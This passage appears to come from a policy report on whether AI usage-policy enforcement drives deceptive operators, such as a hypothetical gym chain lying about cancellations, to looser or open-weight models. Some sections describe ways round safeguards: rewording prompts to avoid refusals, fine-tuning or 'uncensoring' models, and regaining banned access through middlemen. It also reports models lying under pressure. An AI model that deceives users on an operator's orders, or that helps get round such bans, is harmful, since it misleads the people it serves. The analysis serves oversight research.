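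A slightly worse chatbot could cancel the benefit of switching. If the present one helps to sell $1 million of memberships a year, a replacement that sold 3% less would lose the gym $30,000 in revenue. A lower price, however, could be a stronger reason to switch than the contract. A gym that spent its $60,000 on Claude Opus 5.5 would save $30,000 by switching to K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's service, if the two models used the same number of tokens. That is more than it would save by escaping both suspension and the indemnity, and an honest gym would save the same $30,000.

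Moving to a vendor whose policy looks strict but is loosely enforced is worth even less. If xAI had a 1% chance of suspending the gym instead of 5%, the expected cost of suspension would fall by $8,000. The expected cost of the indemnity would stay about the same, because xAI's indemnity is at least as broad as the current vendor's.

### When the provider's model refuses to lie

If the current provider's model won't give the false answer, the gym earns nothing from the lie unless it switches, in which case it could earn $330,000. It could then spend thirteen times as much on moving as in the first case and still break even.

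Other assumptions change the size of the difference but never reverse it. If the model obeys, leaving spares the gym the expected cost of the contract. That saving cannot be worth more to the gym than the whole profit from lying elsewhere, since it always has the option of stopping. If the model refuses, leaving restores that whole profit. In symbols, with G for the gain, L for the expected legal cost and C for the expected contract cost, and as long as G is greater than L:

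value of leaving if the model obeys = the smaller of C and G − L

value of leaving if the model refuses = G − L

The table applies this to the gym, before moving costs and ignoring differences in price and quality.

| Assumption | Leaving is worth, if the model obeys | Leaving is worth, if the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $25,000 | $330,000 |
| One claim in five names the provider | $13,000 | $330,000 |
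| 50% chance of suspension | $115,000 | $330,000 |
| 30% chance of a claim | $55,000 | $190,000 |
| 50% chance of a claim | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 60% chance of a claim | $0 | $0 |
| Gain of $80,000 instead of $400,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The two columns are equal when lying is unprofitable under the contract but would be profitable without it. With a 50% chance of a claim, the gym would lose $35,000 a year by lying through its present provider, so the indemnity and the threat of suspension deter it. It could make $50,000 by lying through Gemma. The smaller chain with a gain of $80,000 is in the same position. These are the operators whose behaviour the contract can change, but it no longer deters them if moving costs less than the amount in the table. At a 60% chance of a claim, the law makes the lie unprofitable with any provider, so the gym has no reason to move.

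A model may also refuse only some of the time. If it gave the honest answer to a fifth of the members who asked, the gym would lose $80,000 of its gain, and changing supplier would be worth $105,000. This assumes the gym's expected costs stayed the same, although a claim might be smaller if fewer members were deceived.

Quick suspensions have much the same effect as refusals. A gym that knew its provider would cut it off after three months would expect to lose nine months of gains, or $300,000, unless it moved. Clauses that only add to the gym's expected costs give it little reason to leave, but a provider that stops the lie takes away nearly everything the gym was earning from it. Better enforcement therefore protects the provider's own end users more, but also gives deceptive operators a stronger reason to switch suppliers.

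The figure of $330,000 is an upper limit, because the gym could avoid refusals without changing supplier. It could reword its instruction as a plain rule that members cancel by letter, which a model has little reason to doubt. Refusals should give operators the most reason to leave when the model can recognise the lie for itself, as when a companion app's characters claim to be human. Even there, Claude stayed in character in effectively all the dating-app exchanges that Anthropic sampled, so refusals gave the studio no reason to leave.

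The calculation also holds only if the next model will lie, which seems fairly likely given how readily models lied under pressure in the MASK tests. If an open-weight model did refuse, the operator could fine-tune it on examples of the desired answers. The Kimi K3 licence expressly permits fine-tuning, and no supplier would be monitoring it. This would take some skill, and the gym might need to hire someone willing to do it.

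### Getting back in through a middleman

A suspended operator might prefer to keep using the same model by buying it through a middleman. Both companies' policies now restrict this. OpenAI requires approval for services that pass on direct access to its models, which lets the company ask a middleman how it screens customers before the gym signs up.

Anthropic forbids reselling, proxying or otherwise providing access to Claude "through unauthorized means". Its examples are services that send customers' requests through consumer subscriptions and services that misrepresent which product is making the request. Cloud companies and authorised resellers may sell Claude, but a separate rule against evading bans forbids them to give access to anyone Anthropic has banned. If Anthropic banned the gym, an authorised reseller would risk its own account by serving it.

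The line between a middleman and an ordinary product is not always clear. Suppose a software company sells ready-made chatbots to gyms and lets each gym write its own instructions. OpenAI exempts applications that only use its models to power their features, and this looks like one. But a gym that writes the whole system prompt controls the model almost as fully as if it had its own account. OpenAI's policy does not define direct access, whereas Moonshot's licence tests for selling access by whether the outsider can "exercise meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A deceptive operator's easiest way back to OpenAI's models may be through such a product, because the software company holds the account and OpenAI may never learn the operator's name.

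Unauthorised resellers are unlikely to ask for approval, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to find them before acting against them. Such resellers are poor suppliers for a gym that needs its chat window to work every day, because some have secretly supplied a different model and one ban can cut off all of a reseller's customers. A studio that works through throwaway accounts may accept these risks.

Neither rule applies to Gemma, Qwen or Kimi. A gym that Anthropic has banned would need a willing middleman to regain access to Claude, but it can download Gemma 4 immediately without explaining why.

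## Do operators leave because of the rules?

No published study appears to follow deceptive operators from a strict provider to a looser one. Plenty of evidence shows that businesses change models often and now send much of their traffic to open-weight ones, but most of this switching has simpler explanations than the rules, such as price.

### What would count as displacement

Displacement happens when a strict provider's rule, or its enforcement, ends a deceptive use on that provider's model and the same use continues on a looser supplier's model. The gym chain would be a clear case if its provider suspended it over its chatbot's false answer about cancelling and the chatbot was giving the same answer on Gemma 4 a week later.

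A gym that moved to Gemma 4 to save money, or to keep members' data on its own computers, would not count as leaving because of the rules, even if it kept lying and its members were no better off. If a gym did leave because of the rules but then stopped lying, the rules would have worked.

Records of who switched can undercount or overcount the operators that left because of the rules. An operator that plans to deceive people might read Anthropic's policy before building anything and start with an open-weight model, so it would never appear among Anthropic's former customers even though the rules displaced it. Many operators also use several models at once. The studio behind the dating apps ran its characters on Claude while another company's model drafted messages for its human workers, so its use of a second model doesn't show that Anthropic's rules drove it away.

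### Traffic to open-weight models

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which developers can send requests to many companies' models. Open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that their share had reached 56% by August, and in October heise online (2026) put it above 70%.

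Price could explain much of the use of open-weight models. In August, they accounted for 56% of tokens but only 14% of estimated spending, so an average token from a proprietary model cost nearly eight times as much. A few heavy users may also account for much of the open-weight traffic, since only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June.

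A provider can lose share while its business grows. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 32% in June to 30% in July. It also reports that total spending rose by 37% in July while the average price per token fell by 13.6%. The total number of tokens must therefore have grown by almost 60%, and Anthropic's by almost half.

Open-weight models' share of tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter rose similarly, from about a third in late 2025 to 69% by June 2026, according to the venture investor Tunguz. Tunguz also found that traffic to open-weight models jumps when developers release new ones. This suggests that customers are trying new products, though some may also dislike a provider's rules.

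OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending, and it excludes requests that customers keep private. A gym that ran Gemma 4 on its own machine would not appear in either company's figures. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

Deceptive operators would be hard to see in these totals even if all of them used OpenRouter. At an average of $4 per million tokens, the gym's $60,000 a year buys about 290 million tokens a week. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) puts OpenRouter's volume at 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. If a thousand gyms like this one had switched models that week, they would have moved about 0.14% of the total.

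### Role-play and companion apps

Role-play traffic is more relevant, because companion apps can mislead users about whether a character is human. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter. Role-play made up about 52% of open-weight models' traffic. Proprietary models' share of all role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year.

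Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play partly because content filters constrain them less. This is the closest the usage data come to showing that customers choose a model for its looser rules. But the rules that matter here are probably those on sexual content. The classifier labelled about 15% of role-play tokens as adult material and had no category for deception.

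The share could also have fallen without anyone leaving. If proprietary models handled 70 of 100 units of role-play in May, and still handled 70 after the total had grown to 167, their share would be 42%. OpenRouter has since grown much faster than that, with weekly volume rising about 29-fold in the year to November 2026.

Deceptive operators may also be missing from the sample. The classifier processed only the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. A dating-app studio that was deceiving its users would have had good reason to refuse the discount. Many of the customers who accepted it may have been individuals writing stories for themselves. All five authors worked for OpenRouter or for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Both companies gain if customers value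 a service that makes switching easy.

### Models with the refusals removed

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse some requests before releasing them. Other people then undo this training and publish "uncensored" versions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 of these versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with an average of 15,461 downloads.

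That makes about 179 million downloads, but nobody knows how many people or businesses made them. One developer's software may fetch the same files hundreds of times, and the average model had only seven "likes" on the site.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) looked at what developers built with such models. Between January 2024 and March 2026 they found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies and 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended one. They classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious. When they sorted the same projects by function, general-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

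The timing suggests that developers cared most about convenience. In November 2025 a tool called Heretic let users remove a model's refusals with a single command, and the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338. But the number of new projects had already started to climb in mid-2025, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The start of that climb coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that makes models easy to install on an ordinary computer.

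None of this shows that the developers had used a stricter provider before, let alone left one because of a rule. Garcia and colleagues relied on a single AI classifier without human checks. They could also see only public projects, and a business would normally keep its chatbot's code private. The gym chain would have little need for an uncensored model anyway, because an ordinary one would probably follow its instructions.

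Garcia and colleagues' report describes a supplier where operators could switch models very easily. Venice.ai sells access to mainstream models, including Claude, alongside uncensored ones that start at $0.20 per million input tokens. An operator whose companion character ran into a refusal from Claude could choose another model on Venice. Venice's records might show how often customers do this, but the researchers had only public data.

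### The reasons developers give

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used proprietary ones and half used both. Many of these developers therefore adopted open models without leaving proprietary providers.

*Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that 30% of those who chose open models gave lower cost as their main reason and 28% gave privacy. In an earlier survey, described in McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, satisfied users mostly attributed their satisfaction to performance and ease of use.

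Another motive is control over whether a model stays available. In June 2026 a US export-control order made two Claude models unavailable for about 20 days, and businesses that depended on them could do nothing about it. An honest bank might well have added an open-weight model afterwards as a backup. A comparison of traffic before and after June would not distinguish that bank's requests from those of any operator avoiding a usage policy.

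Mozilla reports that 31% of buyers in the survey gave priority to licensing terms and 26% to ownership. These answers may relate to contract terms, but they aren't evidence that anyone objected to a ban on deceiving customers. A company may care about licensing because it wants to modify a model, or because a licence like Moonshot's sets a revenue threshold.

Mozilla, which sponsored the survey, campaigns for open models and urges readers to "Be owners, not renters" in its announcement of the results. This calls for some caution about how it presents the figures, though Mozilla has no obvious reason to understate how many developers dislike usage policies. The greater problem is that a manager who left a provider to keep misleading members is unlikely to say so in a survey.

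### What banned users did next

Threat reports describe people who had a much stronger reason to leave than the average developer, yet several tried to stay. The operator of the banned life-science platform returned to Claude within days, and Moonshot made great efforts to access Claude although it had its own models. Anthropic also describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

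The two groups that wrote covert posts about American data centres and tariffs were probably based in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. They used it anyway, hiding their location with virtual private networks, even though capable Chinese models were available. OpenAI calls the choice ironic and says it cannot determine the reason. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote more convincing American English, or the staff were used to it.

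A case in OpenAI's February 2026 report suggests the opposite. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but posts resembling the plan later appeared online. According to OpenAI, the strategy behind such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally. The forbidden work may have moved to another model, but people could also have written the posts themselves, and the strategy seems to have favoured local models regardless of the refusal.

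These reports are strongly biased towards people who stay. Anthropic sees those who return to Claude, but it may never hear of an operator that downloads Gemma 4 after a ban. Ten published cases of banned users returning covertly would therefore be compatible with a thousand others having left for good.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The best-documented break between a customer and a model provider over usage terms concerned surveillance and weapons, not deception. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Illegal and baseless* also traces the dispute to the department's wish to use the models for weapons and surveillance.

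Besides ending its purchases from Anthropic, the government labelled the company a national-security supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, permanently blocked these measures. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and use another provider.

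Anthropic had also brought a narrower case in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court upheld the supply-chain label on 25 September, with one judge dissenting, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This dispute shows that a large customer may leave rather than accept a rule, and that a provider may let it leave. It is much less clear whether the forbidden uses continued elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break in February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the new terms were not obviously looser on paper. Outsiders cannot check what the department does with OpenAI's models on classified networks.

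The department's case is only partly comparable to the gym chain's. The department told Anthropic what it wanted because it needed permission for uses it intended to defend in public. The gym has no reason to ask, since it can write its instruction and hope nobody notices. The department also insisted that it wanted only lawful uses, whereas lying to members about their rights is unlawful, and most suppliers' terms forbid unlawful uses.

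A closer parallel would be a large retailer that wanted its chatbots to pass as human staff in a country with no disclosure law. It could ask Anthropic for an exception, but Anthropic's policy offers those only to governmental customers. The retailer might then switch to a supplier with no rule against this. No such case seems to have become public.

The dispute has also given some honest operators a reason to leave. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that stopped might have used Claude only to summarise invoices, but in the usage data it would look like any other customer leaving a strict provider.

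### Communities banned from social platforms

Researchers know more about displacement from social media, where they can often follow the same people after a ban. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) compared the forums' members with similar users elsewhere on the site. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

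That study covered only Reddit, so its data don't show what the departed members did on other sites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to the independent websites they set up. Both had fewer active users, fewer newcomers and fewer posts after the move, but the former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

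*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that people who appeared on the lightly moderated network Gab after Twitter or Reddit had suspended them posted more, and more toxically, to a smaller potential audience. Matching accounts across sites finds only people who reappear, so it can't show what share of those suspended gave up.

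If deceptive operators behaved the same way, some would stop, some would stay and behave better, and a smaller group would leave and behave worse. The last outcome seems plausible, because a gym that no longer feared suspension might start lying about refunds as well as cancellations.

The gym, however, could switch models and keep deceiving the same members. A banned forum loses its audience because it depends on Reddit to bring it newcomers, whereas the gym's members reach its chatbot through the gym's own website and will not notice that the model has changed. A dating app depends on the app store in the way a forum depends on Reddit, and would probably lose far more users if it were removed from the store than if it were banned from Claude.

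### Operators that stay

Many operators pay high prices to stay with a strict provider. In July 2026 Anthropic received 65% of the spending on Vercel's gateway for 30% of the tokens, at an average price 4.4 times that of all other developers' tokens. Its usage policy is among the longest in the industry, so the rules evidently don't drive away most of these customers. The rules probably don't attract them either, since the quality of the models is enough to explain their choice.

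Some customers stay because a model fits their work. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the users who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than in later groups. The researcher Frank Nagle told MIT Sloan that companies have valid concerns about the cost of switching, which varies greatly from company to company.

Large companies seem the most attached to proprietary models. In the SlashData survey, the share of proprietary-model users who ran those models in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at the largest companies. For open models, the share rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData attributes the gap to the work of hosting and maintaining open models, and the developers' complaints support that. The gap also fits the idea that large companies, which have more lawyers, value a supplier's compliance work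 and IP cover.

Mozilla also compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. Those who had stopped complained more often about operations, but the two groups complained about compliance at similar rates. If companies were returning to proprietary models for their stricter terms, the developers who had stopped would probably have complained more about compliance too.

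Some evidence suggests that consumers like a provider that enforces limits. Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps in the days after the company's break with the Defense Department. The people who downloaded it were individuals reacting to a political dispute, and the publicity alone would have brought in some of them. No one seems to have surveyed operators on whether a ban on deceiving end users made them more willing to buy.

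The revenue that Anthropic earned from flagged customers in 2026 suggests that rule-breakers also stay. Some of them may since have left or lost access, but deceptive operators that stay because they expect no trouble may well outnumber those that the rules have driven away.

### A test around the November policy changes

Anthropic changed its usage policy on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI changed its policy on 20 November, so researchers could compare what operators did before and after each change. OpenAI's new rule on professional credentials would suit this test best, because anyone can check compliance by asking a chatbot whether it is a registered dietitian. Researchers would need to compare chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models and claimed credentials before the change with similar chatbots that didn't claim any.

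Companies often list the AI suppliers that handle personal data in their privacy documents, which would help identify each chatbot's provider. Since the rule is already in force, researchers would have to find the earlier claims in archived pages and screenshots.

Suppose each group contains 1,100 chatbots. After three months, 275 in the first group have left OpenAI, compared with 220 in the second. About 220 of the first group would probably have left anyway, so the rule accounts for roughly 55 departures. Suppose also that 165 chatbots in the first group stayed with OpenAI and dropped the claim because of the rule, while the other 660 carried on as before. Even if all 55 still claimed credentials on their new models, the rule would have ended three false claims for each one that moved to another model.

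The groups would have to be about this large, because with only 200 chatbots in each, a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Other events could distort the comparison if they affected one group more than the other. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Shops change their chatbots before Christmas, and the EU's new product liability rules apply from 9 December. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models have a half-life of only six weeks on Vercel's gateway. Researchers should therefore count a chatbot as having left only if it changed provider, not if it moved to OpenAI's next model.

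Overall traffic is too noisy to replace such a test. In the week to 22 November, the three US models among OpenRouter's top nine gained almost 30% in tokens while the six Chinese ones lost 6.7%, according to Yicai Global. A rush away from strict American providers would produce the opposite pattern. But in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, Kimi K3.1 Pro's traffic rose by 187% over the thirty days to early December, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose by 9%. One could attribute either pair of figures to the new policies, but new model releases could explain both.

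Researchers could use OpenAI's contracts to separate the rule's effect from that of these events. If the current agreement still ties operators to the policies in force when they last renewed or placed an order, the new rule takes effect at different times for different operators. Researchers could then compare operators that renewed in December with those that will not renew until the summer, since both groups face the same product launches and Christmas period. They would need OpenAI's help, because outsiders don't know the renewal dates. Many operators may also follow the newest policy without checking which version binds them.

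The test would work less well for Anthropic because its new section on deceptive campaigns mostly gathers existing rules. An operator that ignored the old wording has little reason to react to the new wording. If few operators left after 12 November, that might mean only that few had noticed the change.

Suspensions would be more informative, because they force an operator to act. Anthropic and OpenAI know which businesses they have suspended for deceiving people, so they could check each one's product one month and six months later and record whether it was offline, honest or still deceptive. Other providers could tell them whether the operator had opened an account with them, and Anthropic already shares information about misuse with other companies. No provider could confirm that an operator had switched to a model on its own machine, but someone could still check for deception by asking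 the chatbot on the gym's website how to cancel.
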